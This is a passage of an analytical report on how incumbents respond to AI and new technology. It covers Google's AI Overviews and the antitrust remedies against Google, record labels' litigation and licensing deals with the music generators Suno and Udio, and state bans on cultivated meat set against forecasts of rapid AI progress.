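Users did not seem to gain much either. People who never saw the summaries rated their searches as highly as those who did. Google executives told the court that people who use AI Overviews are more satisfied, but those people may differ from others in many ways, a problem that random assignment avoids. In a later article that gives slightly larger estimates of the loss, Agarwal and Sen report that visits from pages with a summary lasted no longer than other visits, and that people were no less likely to leave at once. Google had said that such visits were higher quality.

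The experiment covered only desktop computers and fairly active internet users, so the effect on phones may differ. The results for a third group, whom the extension sent to AI Mode for every search, are harder to interpret because many members dropped out and some installed other extensions to get their normal results back. Those who stayed visited far fewer websites than people using ordinary search.

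Studies using other methods also find fewer clicks when Google shows a summary, though the size of the difference varies. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses records of ordinary browsing and finds that people clicked on a result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. This comparison can't show that summaries caused the difference, because Google may be more likely to show them for questions that a short answer settles anyway.

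Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect of Google's AI Overviews on Wikipedia. They matched about half a million English articles with their German versions, and did the same with French. Google had introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not yet in Germany or France, so the German and French articles show what would probably have happened without them. From May to December 2024, monthly visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to the German ones and by 4.82 per cent relative to the French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

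This figure is smaller partly because only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches. If the whole fall came from American readers, their visits dropped by 12 to 14 per cent. This design is weaker than a randomised experiment, since something else could have reduced English traffic in the same months.

### Publishers' losses and complaints

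News organisations and other websites depend partly on search traffic for advertising income and new subscribers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that up to 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to another website. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, citing the "decimation of search traffic". Business Insider lost 55 per cent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 per cent of its staff.

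AI Overviews cannot explain all of Business Insider's loss, because they existed for only the last year of that period. People also took questions directly to chatbots, and Google often changes its rankings. Publishers face a second loss on sites where Google sells the advertising space. Google showed 14 per cent fewer advertisements on partner sites in the third quarter of 2026, though the cause of that drop is harder to establish.

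Websites have had little power to refuse Google's use of their content for AI. Google lets them opt out of having their content used to train its main models or to inform the Gemini app. But to keep their content out of AI Overviews, they had to block Google entirely, which removed them from its search results. The News/Media Alliance, a news publishers' group, described this choice to the American court. The government proposed a separate opt-out for each Google product, but the judge rejected the proposal because no publisher had testified and the case concerned Google's deals with distributors.

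Publishers have also complained to European antitrust regulators, and the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority are examining AI Overviews. The British authority has proposed an opt-out, but Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would bring visitors back, because Google could still use other sources to answer the question. In their experiment, links inside the summaries produced only about 8 per cent of clicks.

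The losses vary by site. Reddit's shareholders have sued the company, alleging that it played down the damage from Google's changes. Yet Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and the summaries cite it often.

### The 2025 remedies and AI rivals

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. About half of all American searches went through defaults covered by Google's contracts. The government asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, to ban it from paying for default placement, and to order the sale of Android if other measures failed.

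Mehta refused all three in September 2025 because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restrictions, and because a ban on payments could cripple some of the companies that receive them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued that December, instead limits default deals to one year and bars Google from making them exclusive. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors at marginal cost, including a list of the web pages in its index and records of how users respond to results.

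Google must also supply competitors with finished search results under five-year licences. In the first year, a competitor may use them for up to 40 per cent of its American queries. The limit then falls, because the aim is for competitors to build their own search engines.

Google argued that chatbots fell outside the case. Mehta included them because, like search engines, they can answer a wide range of questions, and because he thought Google should not extend its dominance into AI. The judgment therefore bars exclusive deals for Gemini as well as for search. It also lets AI developers that plan to compete with Google in search qualify for the search data and results Google must share.

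OpenAI had already asked Google for a partnership that would let ChatGPT base its answers on Google's search results, which developers call grounding. Google declined, plainly blocking a rival by denying it an input. The judgment may not fully reverse that refusal, because it covers queries from human users and excludes "synthetic" ones, which would probably rule out the searches a chatbot generates for itself. In November 2026 the committee of experts that helps oversee the remedies told Mehta that Google could share results with AI companies while blocking their use for grounding, according to *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026). On those terms ChatGPT could presumably display Google's links but not use them to write its answers.

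The Bell System's history suggests a weakness in this approach. Free access to Bell's patents did little for rival telephone makers as long as Bell controlled the customers. Google now has to share data but can keep paying to be the default search engine. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) reports that state governments told the appeals court Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Chatbots depend less on defaults than search engines do because people choose to open them, but OpenAI was still willing to share revenue with Apple to have ChatGPT built into Apple's devices.

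The remedies were still not fully in place at the end of October 2026, when Mehta said the delays were becoming a concern. Both sides have appealed. The federal government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, while Google wants it to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it won its position on merit. The court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

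### Replacement or steering

AI Overviews are a clear case of steering. Google took a technology that could have made the results page unnecessary and used it to improve the top of that page. The advertisements earned as much as before, and most of the cost fell on the websites the summaries draw on. Steering was cheaper for Google than it would be for an oil company, because Google could attach its advertising business to the new product.

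With AI Mode, Google comes closer to replacing its own product. It is promoting AI Mode even though it earns less per question than the search product it may displace, which few incumbents do willingly. Pichai compares this to the move from computers to phones, when Google improved the product first and worked out how to make money from it later. Google is already moving AI Mode closer to the old advertising model. In October 2026 it announced advertisements there in ten more countries, and in follow-up questions from American users. Advertisers with ordinary search campaigns are included automatically and cannot opt out of AI Mode alone.

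The Gemini app has some of the independence that Christensen recommended. Hsiao told the court that if people have to search after using Gemini, the product has failed. But Hsiao also described a wish to pass shopping questions back to search, so the separate unit still had to consider its parent's sales. The same problem weakens such units in Igami's disk drive model.

Google will find it harder to steer AI's development if people stop looking at lists of products. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become an assistant that could find and buy a pair of shoes, and Google is developing Gemini to handle everyday tasks too. A buyer who leaves the choice to an assistant doesn't click on ads, so Google would need another way to charge the shoe company, such as a commission on the sale.

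## Record companies and AI music generators

Record companies have changed how the two best-known AI music generators work, because they own many of the recordings the developers used for training. They do not build the generators themselves, whereas Google steered AI search by building it.

A music generator turns a written request, such as "a sad country song about a lost dog", into a finished track with vocals. The leading ones come from two American start-ups, Suno and Udio. To train a model, a developer copies a very large number of recordings, and the model derives statistical patterns from them. Copyright lets the owner of a recording refuse permission to copy it. An owner who agrees can set conditions that the law doesn't require, such as barring users from downloading the songs they make.

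### Three owners and millions of musicians

Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group control most of the recorded music that people buy and stream. Musicians who sign with a large label usually give it control of their recordings in return for an advance and royalties, so these three companies can decide the terms for most famous recordings. Their trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), coordinated their lawsuits. Each company expects a large part of anything they win, so each has a reason to pay for a long case, as Olson's theory predicts. Session musicians usually own none of the recordings they play on and could not afford to sue.

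Songwriters organise through collecting societies such as Germany's GEMA and Denmark's Koda, which license songs and pass on the royalties. Writers join to get paid, and the societies can then sue on their behalf. In Music Week's *PRS For Music joins Koda in Danish legal action against Suno*, Koda's chief executive, Gorm Arildsen, says fragmentation is especially harmful when creators must face multibillion-dollar companies alone.

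### The 2024 lawsuits

In June 2024 the three labels sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York for "mass infringement" of copyright. They alleged that both companies had copied their recordings for training without permission, and they listed 560 of the recordings in the Suno case. Starting in September 2025, they added a claim that the start-ups had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Udio replied that the law prohibits bypassing technology that stops people from hearing a work, but not technology that stops them from copying it.

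Suno has admitted in court that it copied training audio from YouTube with a downloading program. It argues that this was legal under fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, because the copying took place out of public view and served to make new songs. It also accuses the labels of using copyright to extend a monopoly.

The labels could win on the YouTube claim even if training itself is lawful. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but refused to excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. The labels hope to show that Suno also obtained its material unlawfully, according to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026).

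### What the settlements changed

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both start-ups the following month. The table lists the main published terms of two of these deals.

| Term | Universal and Udio | Warner and Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A new service trained on authorised and licensed music | New licensed models, after which Suno retires the old ones |
| Downloads | None, so songs stay on Udio | Paid accounts only, with a monthly limit and the option to buy more |
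| Voices and likenesses | Artists choose whether to take part | Artists choose, for their names, images, voices and compositions |
| Payment | A settlement payment and continuing licence income, amounts not published | A share of Suno's revenue, percentage not published |
| Equity | None announced | None announced, though Suno bought Warner's concert-listing service, Songkick |

Suno kept unlimited downloads in its professional tool, Studio, according to *A new chapter in music creation* by its chief executive, Shulman. Udio stopped all downloads as soon as it settled. After its users protested, it gave them 48 hours to retrieve their songs, according to LexisNexis' *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads*. In July 2026, Udio added copy-protection software to the songs on its platform. Its new service appears to have been delayed from 2026 to 2027.

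Universal calls Udio's design a walled garden, meaning that songs made there cannot leave the platform. Universal wants to keep generated songs off streaming services because those services mostly divide subscription money according to plays. If a service has $1,000 to share among 1,000 plays and 50 of those plays go to generated songs, $50 goes to whoever uploaded them instead of to labels and musicians.

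Udio won Universal over by agreeing to replace its general song generator with a service for remixing the work of artists who consent. Suno wants to offer remixes but keep its general generator, and its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argues for "open studios, not walled gardens". In Complete Music Update's view, this is why Universal is still suing Suno.

| Label | Udio, December 2026 | Suno, December 2026 |
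|---|---|---|
| Universal | Licensed | Suing |
| Sony | Suing | Suing |
| Warner | Licensed | Licensed |

Smaller music companies have also made deals with Udio or Suno. Udio has licences from the music publisher Kobalt and from Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. Suno has signed deals with BMG and the distributor Believe, which had blocked Suno's songs as recently as April 2026. Universal has licensed its music for remix tools from Spotify and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. The ElevenLabs tool will cover only "participating artists", according to Universal Music Group (2026).

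### Suno's licensed model and the second lawsuit

Suno released its licensed models, v6, on 9 September 2026 and retired the earlier ones. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026), its product chief, Jack Brody, says Suno trained v6 from scratch on its partners' music and data from users, without recordings from Universal or Sony. He attributes many of the improvements to the models' design and tuning, not to the music. If he is right, Universal and Sony cannot stop Suno by refusing a licence, because part of the world's recorded music is enough to train a good generator.

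Universal and Sony sued Suno again within weeks, over the user data. Suno makes two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers. The labels argue that these preferences exist only because Suno had already copied their recordings, and they call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" in a filing quoted in MusicRadar's *Suno’s v6 is not a fresh start*. Suno says the claims are wrong on the facts and the law. If a court sided with the labels, a developer that licensed new training music would still have to discard what it had learned from users of the old model.

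The second case covers at least 60,202 recordings, compared with 560 in the first. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work, so the most Suno could owe for copyright infringement rises from $84 million to about $9 billion, well above investors' $5.4 billion valuation of the company in June 2026. Courts can award less than the maximum. Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 a book, and at that rate 60,202 recordings would cost about $180 million. Suno could probably survive that, since Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that its annual recurring revenue exceeded $300 million in February.

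Suno has asked the court to pause the second case until a judge rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Sony is pursuing a similar strategy against Udio, claiming $4.5 billion over 30,000 songs.

### Europe and Canada

European Union law permits some copying for data analysis unless the copyright owner objects, but it has no general fair-use rule. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, finding that Suno had infringed copyright. Schwarzkopp reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (2026) that Suno rejects the ruling and is considering an appeal.

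The collecting society Koda sued Suno in Denmark in November 2025, and Britain's PRS for Music joined the case in December 2026, adding songs by Coldplay and Oasis to the evidence. Canada's collecting society, SOCAN, sued in September. These societies represent songwriters, whose rights in a song are separate from a label's rights in a recording of it. A developer that settled with all three labels could still face claims over the songs.

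### Napster and the streaming licences

The labels have been through something similar. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers for free. The labels sued within months, and Napster shut down in 2001 after losing in an appeals court, but other file-sharing services replaced it. By the RIAA's count, American revenue from recorded music fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $6.7 billion in 2015. Revenue did not pass the 1999 figure until 2021, when it reached about $15 billion, and it was still well below the 1999 level after adjusting for inflation.

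Subscription streaming brought most of the recovery. Spotify launched in 2008 with licences from the big labels, which also received shares in the company. Warner sold its shares for about $500 million in 2018. Winning in court had not restored the labels' income, which recovered when listeners had a legal service that was easier to use than piracy.

Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, has applied that lesson. In Mint's *Record labels are in a spin over AI music*, he says the courts might take years to rule on fair use, and if a partner is willing to pay now, "why would I wait?" The first licence with a music generator came 16 months after the 2024 lawsuits, while Spotify launched nine years after Napster.

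Record labels have less bargaining power over AI music generators than over streaming services. Spotify has to keep renewing its licences because its customers want to hear particular recordings. A music generator needs the recordings only during training. Once the developer has a good model, a label's threat to withdraw its music has force only if the licence also requires the developer to withdraw the model. Warner got Suno to retire its older models, but the companies have not published what happens to Suno's v6 model when the licence ends.

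### Who gets the money

Kyncl called the Suno deal "a victory for the creative community". Whether musicians benefit depends partly on their labels, because Suno pays its partners and leaves them to distribute the money. The sums are probably small so far. Streaming services pay out roughly 70 per cent of their revenue. If Suno did the same with $300 million, all rightsholders together would share $210 million, or 1.4 per cent of American recorded-music revenue in 2021.

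Artists also have less control over training than over their voices. Warner's artists can refuse to let users make songs with their voices or compositions, but Brody says Warner chose which music to hand over for training. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reports that the labels are paid from the launch, while artists must wait for products that do not yet exist. Universal hopes 1,000 of its artists will join its own AI products, but by October 2026 no company had named a major star as a participant.

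The American Federation of Musicians, a union whose members include session players, sued Warner and Universal in June 2026 for a share of their income from AI. Its contract requires a label to pay the musicians on a recording when the label puts the recording to a "new use", and the union argues that AI training counts as a new use. The labels disagree and have asked the judge to dismiss the case, stressing that the union's lawyer conceded in court that the two sides have no agreement on AI. If the judge accepts the labels' argument, session players may have to negotiate for AI payments in a future contract.

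The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists have filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses. Suno has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that copyright does not protect a musician's style (Adlin 2026, *AI Co. Suno Seeks Toss Of Musicians' Claims It Copies Styles*). Suno is right that copyright does not cover style as such. This limits what any copyright licence can do for musicians who write advertising jingles or background music, since a customer who wants a familiar style often does not care who performs it.

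Independent companies are divided. Merlin licensed Udio's walled garden but had not signed with Suno by June 2026, according to *Suno's product chief details its AI safeguards* (Wieduwilt, 2026). The publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno in August for damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and does not intend to settle. Believe's deal is more generous in one respect, since it adds music only from artists and labels that agree to take part.

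The restrictions on downloads probably help musicians more than the revenue share does, because they reduce the number of generated songs competing for streaming money. Musicians benefit from that regardless of their contract terms. Only Udio's complete ban has this effect in full, because Suno's paying customers can still publish the songs they generate.

### If training is fair use

A ruling that training is fair use would take away much of the labels' leverage. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) finds no settled answer in American law. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on another company's case summaries. One reason was harm to a developing market in licences for training data. The labels' licences are evidence of such a market, so each deal Warner signs may strengthen Universal's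 case against Suno. But the court also noted that ROSS's tool could not generate new text, and Suno's models generate new songs.

In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's AI would flood the market for their books. Music companies have more evidence of a flood. The streaming service Deezer found that AI-generated songs rose from 18 per cent of new tracks in early 2025 to about half by October 2026, or roughly 90,000 a day. But music companies have more trouble showing that these songs reduce their sales, because hardly anyone listens to them. According to TechRadar's *Tidal says it’s ‘banning’ AI music from December*, 96 per cent of the generated tracks on the streaming service Tidal had no plays in 90 days.

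Universal could also bring patent claims, which would not depend on fair use. Music IP Holdings (2026) announced in August that Universal could use its portfolio of more than 24 patents against unlicensed AI services. The patents cover steps such as checking a user's request, watermarking a song and paying rightsholders. A company could infringe them without copying any music, though it could also challenge the patents or design its service to avoid them.

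### Downloadable models and streaming services

The labels could change Suno and Udio because those companies run their models on their own computers and can switch features off. The labels cannot do this with a model that people have already downloaded. ACE-Step, which the Chinese companies ACE Studio and StepFun released in 2025, is free to download and can generate songs on a home computer. A label could sue the developers, but that would not remove the copies people already have.

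Most AI-generated music still seems to come from one company, Suno, to which Tidal attributes 94 per cent of the tracks it has labelled as AI. Suno's limits on downloads could therefore considerably reduce the amount of generated music reaching streaming services, but the limits would have less effect if its heaviest users moved to downloadable models.

Songs made at home still need a streaming service to earn royalties, and those services depend on the big labels' catalogues. On 4 December 2026 YouTube said it would stop paying subscription royalties on fully AI-generated music, according to Hindustan Times' *YouTube changes AI Music monetisation rules* (2026). Tidal will start deleting about 29 million generated tracks on 9 December. Both measures apply whichever model made the song, provided the services can recognise it as AI-generated.

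The labels may lose influence even if this works. Mark Mulligan of the consultancy MIDiA Research expects AI to help new artists succeed without a record deal. Michael Nash of Universal thinks fraudsters gain most from cheaply made music, and that stars will stay scarce because their success depends on marketing and promotion. Nash has an interest in that view, but Tidal's figures support his point about cheaply made music, since most of it finds no audience.

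Policing uploads also hurts some human musicians. In September 2026, Universal sued DistroKid, which delivers independent artists' music to streaming services, and DistroKid removed some recordings in response. In UA.News' *DistroKid видалила частину треків через позов UMG*, musicians complain that they lost songs made without AI. One, McGwire, says DistroKid took down six tracks without warning, including a cover of Stevie Wonder's "Isn't She Lovely" that he had a licence to release.

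## Meat producers, cultivated-meat bans and rapid AI progress

Livestock farmers own nothing that makers of cultivated meat need, so they could not set terms for it as record companies did for AI music. Many backed laws against it instead. AI has played little part in the dispute so far. Some people expect rapid progress in AI to make cultivated meat cheap, but selling it would be illegal in eight American states.

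Companies make cultivated meat by growing cells from a living animal, a fertilised egg or a cell bank in steel tanks, where they feed them a mixture of water, sugar, fats and vitamins. They then form the result into cutlets or nuggets (Fox 7 Austin, *Challenge to Texas lab-grown meat ban can move forward, federal judge says*, 2026). The first hamburger made this way cost $300,000 in 2013. American regulators allowed two Californian start-ups, Upside Foods and Good Meat, to sell cultivated chicken in June 2023, but for the next three years hardly anyone could buy it outside a few restaurants.

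In November 2026 Upside began supplying restaurants, corporate campuses and universities in California. Ataman (2026), in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*, reports that the price is close to that of premium organic chicken and that Upside's tanks can produce more than a million pounds a year. The product contains soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil, so its price isn't a measure of what pure cultivated chicken costs per pound. Americans ate about 8 billion chickens in 2021, according to UA.News' *Upside Foods plans 1 million pounds of cultivated chicken yearly*. At four pounds of meat per bird, Upside could supply only about one pound in 32,000 of that chicken.

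### Eight state bans

Most of the bans became law well before that launch. The dates below come mainly from *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, by Stone, Christopherson and Whitest.

| State | Start of the ban | End |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Signed May 2024, in force since July 2024 | None set |
| Alabama | Passed 2024 | None set |
| Mississippi | Passed 2025 | None set |
| Montana | Passed 2025 | None set |
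| Nebraska | Signed May 2025 | None set |
| Indiana | In force since July 2025 | June 2027 |
| Texas | In force since September 2025 | September 2027 |
| South Dakota | In force since July 2026 | June 2031 |

Louisiana has also passed a ban, but it will take effect only if the US Supreme Court rules such laws constitutional. South Dakota's legislators voted against a ban in 2025. According to Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*, they passed a permanent ban a year later, Governor Larry Rhoden vetoed it, and they then agreed on a five-year ban, having first proposed ten years.

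Cattle ranchers supported several of these laws. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the heads of the cattlemen's associations in Florida and Alabama stood beside their governors at the signings, and News From The States reports that the Texas beef industry backed that state's bill. Politicians also had their own reasons. Governor Ron DeSantis presented Florida's law as a defence against a "global elite", and the state's agriculture commissioner, Wilton Simpson, who owns a farm, called the product "Frankenmeat", according to WLRN's *Appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026). A ban was also an easy way to please rural voters, because almost nobody was selling or eating the product.

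Some farmers asked for labels instead of bans. In Virginia, farmers and cattlemen pushed for a labelling law that took effect in July 2026, and told legislators they would accept cultivated meat on the market if buyers could recognise it, according to WTKR's *Lab-grown meat*. By RFD-TV's count, 23 states now have labelling rules for alternatives to conventional meat. These rules leave the product on sale, but the required wording can hurt sales. Once Indiana's ban ends, sellers there will have to print "This is an imitation meat product" on the package.

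### Why the packers opposed the bans

The companies that slaughter and process animals, known as packers, are few and large. Tyson, JBS, Cargill and National Beef slaughter roughly 85 per cent of the country's grain-fed cattle, which come from hundreds of thousands of ranches. The packers organised most easily, as Olson's theory of lobbying would predict, but they opposed the bans. Their trade association, the Meat Institute, whose members make more than 95 per cent of American beef, pork, turkey and processed meat, wrote to Alabama's leaders while the state's bill was pending. In *Opposition to SB 23*, it argued that federal law overrode the bill and that the ban would restrict consumer choice and stifle innovation. It had sent Florida a similar letter.

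Packers and ranchers have different interests because packers buy cattle and ranchers sell them. A packer could sell cultivated chicken through the same supermarkets as its other products, but a rancher's land and herd can't be converted to producing it. Tyson and Cargill bought small stakes in Upside, then called Memphis Meats, and JBS bought control of BioTech Foods, a Spanish cultivated-meat company. A ban would have reduced the value of these hedges.

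Meatpackers also sell nationwide and don't want each state deciding which meat is legal. The pork industry lost that argument in 2023, when the Supreme Court left in place a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs.

Ranchers were not united either. Sigrid Johannes of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association told Fortune (2024), "We’re not afraid of competing with these products in the marketplace." In 2025, Nebraska ranchers and meat industry groups spoke against a ban in their state, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Free trade over fear* (2025). Nebraska passed it anyway. The largest companies thus failed to stop a law presented as protecting the industry, which suggests that money and concentration mattered less here than support from governors and ranchers.

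### The lawsuits

Upside sued Florida in 2024. In September 2025, Upside and Wildtype, a Californian cultivated-salmon company, sued Texas the day after that state's ban took effect.

In both cases Upside argued that the federal Poultry Products Inspection Act overrides the state's ban. The Act prevents states from adding requirements for the ingredients, premises or operations of a federally inspected plant. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in the Florida case in March 2026. The judges found that the Act stops states from telling a plant how to operate but lets them ban a product altogether, according to Mondaq's *Lab-Grown Meat Meets The Supremacy Clause*. Judge Andrew Brasher compared Florida's law to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026). The trial judge in Texas had reached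 the same conclusion in January.

The companies also argue that the bans violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which courts read as forbidding states to discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Both trial judges have allowed this claim to proceed. The companies' best evidence is what legislators said about their aims. A sponsor of the Texas bill told the state House that "the goal of this bill is to protect our agriculture industry", according to the Institute for Justice, the law firm representing both companies. But the Texas ban also applies to cultivated meat made in Texas, and California's pork law survived partly because it treated local and outside producers alike.

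The Texas judge refused to suspend the ban during the case, partly because the companies did so little business in the state, according to the National Agricultural Law Center (2026). Wildtype had supplied a single Austin restaurant for about two months. The early ban had kept the companies from building a business large enough that its loss might have persuaded the judge. The companies appealed and filed their *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026) in June.

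### Intelligence explosion, industrial explosion

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, discusses whether established meat companies would survive an AI takeoff, a rapid rise in AI's abilities far beyond today's. It divides the takeoff into two stages. In an intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI, and each better version speeds up work on the next. In an industrial explosion, robots build factories that make more and better robots, so physical production also accelerates.

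Farming depends less on mental work than almost any other industry, so the post's author expects an intelligence explosion alone to change it little. An industrial explosion, with cheap robots and factories, could change it a great deal. The author thinks the intelligence explosion may already be starting, but the industrial explosion is still only a forecast.

Drawing on Christensen's theory of disruption, the post sets out four conditions that make it easier for start-ups to replace incumbents:

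- Technology changes faster than the incumbents can react.
- The new way of operating differs so much from the old one that incumbents find it hard to copy.
- The new way has a large competitive advantage, such as a much lower price.
- Start-ups can raise enough capital to grow before the incumbents respond.

The post concludes that a takeoff could meet the first three conditions but expresses less confidence about the fourth. It suggests that a takeoff may be the only time when industrial animal farming is open to disruption. It does not discuss the state bans, which affect each condition differently.

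### Speed against a law

Rapid change hurts a slow company because the company has to respond to it. A meatpacker would need to recognise the threat, find the money, build tanks and retrain or dismiss slaughterhouse workers, and a start-up could take its customers in the meantime. A state that has already banned the product doesn't need to do anything more. Even if Upside cut its costs by 90% in a year, selling its chicken in Florida would still be a crime. The ban would last until legislators repealed it or a court struck it down, and AI that designs better cell lines does not make legislatures or appeals courts work faster.

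Legislators have so far moved faster than the start-ups, passing eight bans in under two years. Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy* cites industry experts who thought cultivated meat would take 10 to 15 years to become common in grocery stores. That estimate may be too cautious given Upside's launch, but the company's chief executive, Uma Valeti, still expects to reach grocery stores only in the "mid term".

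Timing matters most for the temporary bans. Texas's ban ends in September 2027, and the legislature can extend it in the regular session that begins that January. If cultivated chicken still costs as much as organic chicken then, few Texans will object. A sharp fall in price in 2028 would come too late to influence that vote, and might lead ranchers elsewhere to demand bans of their own. Fast progress could therefore increase legal resistance.

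### An operating model that is easy to ban

A cultivated-meat plant resembles a brewery more than a slaughterhouse. This gives a start-up some protection from being copied by meatpackers, which have invested billions in buildings designed for carcasses and have long contracts for live animals.

A ban on cultivated meat is easy to write without affecting ranchers. The Texas law defines the banned product as food made by harvesting animal cells and replicating them in a growth medium, and no rancher's product fits that description. A start-up that used robots and AI to raise ordinary chickens more cheaply could sell them legally in all fifty states. The bans therefore steer AI's use in farming as well as blocking one product, because they give investors a reason to prefer applying AI to live animals.

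### When a ban stops protecting ranchers

A large price advantage for cultivated meat could undermine the bans even if they stayed in force. The eight states with bans have a little over a fifth of the American population. If cultivated meat took half of meat sales everywhere else, conventional producers would lose nearly two-fifths of the national market. Texas produces almost 15 per cent of the country's beef but has about 9 per cent of its people, so its ranchers depend on customers in other states. Their cattle would also sell for less, because buyers pay much the same wherever the animal was raised.

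The fall in price would also give some buyers a reason to fight for repeal, most likely restaurant and supermarket chains, which are few and would each save far more than any household. The packers already oppose bans and would gain more from repeal if they sold cultivated meat themselves. Cultivated meat now sells at organic-chicken prices, so nobody with much influence has a strong reason to spend money on repeal.

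Foreign producers could not sell in Florida either, since the ban covers sales as well as manufacture. But they could expand the industry without American customers, much as Chinese factories and German demand expanded the solar industry. Singapore already allows cultivated meat, and China's agriculture ministry included it in a five-year research plan. The US government could still keep out imports, as it has with Chinese electric cars. The bill that two senators introduced in 2024 would only have kept cultivated meat out of school lunches.

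This route depends on foreign governments and on costs falling a long way. The only evidence observed so far is one blended product sold at a premium price, and the rest is a forecast.

### Money for growth

The bans probably do the most damage by discouraging investment. Wildtype's brief Texas launch and abrupt shutdown complicated its talks with investors, according to Hoodline's *Austin omakase caught in crossfire* (2026). A factory takes many years to pay for itself, so investors worry about states that might ban the product as well as those that already have. The heads of 38 venture funds opposed Florida's proposed ban in 2024, when investors had already put almost $3 billion into the industry, according to Florida Politics' *Biotech investors urge Florida lawmakers to reject lab-grown meat ban*.

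Believer Meats, one of the better-funded companies and also backed by Tyson, has since gone out of business. In June 2026 Upside confirmed that it was interested in buying Believer's factory (Harvey 2026, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*). Failures like this let surviving companies expand cheaply, but they also frighten lenders.

An AI takeoff could make it harder or easier for cultivated-meat start-ups to raise money. According to the Forum post, demand for computing and power might make capital expensive for everyone else, or AI might create so much wealth that investors struggle to find uses for it. In the second case, a start-up could withstand losing a fifth of its market.

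### If incumbents use AI first

AI that makes cultivated meat cheaper should also make ordinary meat cheaper. This is the main objection in *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete*, which gives AI a 32 per cent chance of making them obsolete, assuming humanity survives. That figure is the product of two personal estimates, so the reasoning is more useful than the number. If both kinds of meat are cheap, people will buy the one they prefer, and there is no evidence yet that they prefer cultivated meat. About 60 per cent of people in a 2024 Purdue University survey were willing to try it, but that doesn't show they would buy it regularly.

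The cost of feed weakens this objection somewhat. Feed is the largest cost of raising a chicken, and robots would not change how much a bird has to eat. Cultivated meat has a similar problem because its cells need nutrients, but Upside says it has already cut that cost sharply, and the industry is young enough to have more savings to find.

Established farmers also have easier access to public money. The federal government already pays up to 75 per cent of the cost of some conservation measures on farms, and in April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would raise the limit to 90 per cent for precision farming technology. That money would help existing livestock farmers buy sensors and software. According to Christensen's theory, incumbents will adopt tools that improve their existing way of working and grow stronger. A packer with decades of data on feed, disease and prices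 would have an advantage over a newcomer using the same AI.

*How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* raises the possibility that AGI would pursue the aims of whoever controls it, which could be a government or company influenced by the livestock lobby. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Under that kind of control, it might not replace factory farms for wasting land and water, as animal advocates sometimes assume it would. A commenter on the Forum version of the essay, a non-technical Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, suggested removing legal barriers to cultivated meat before the technology is ready. If the law lags behind, people advised by AI may decide that cultivated meat is not worth pursuing.

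### Factory farming as a precedent

Another commenter disputed the claim that animal farming has been hard to disrupt, arguing that industrial farming was one of the fastest disruptions in history. It began only after the Second World War and has remade how farmers raise animals within eighty years, as *Animals Need Us to Be Rich* also describes. The Forum post's author accepted the point and narrowed the claim to farming that has already industrialised.

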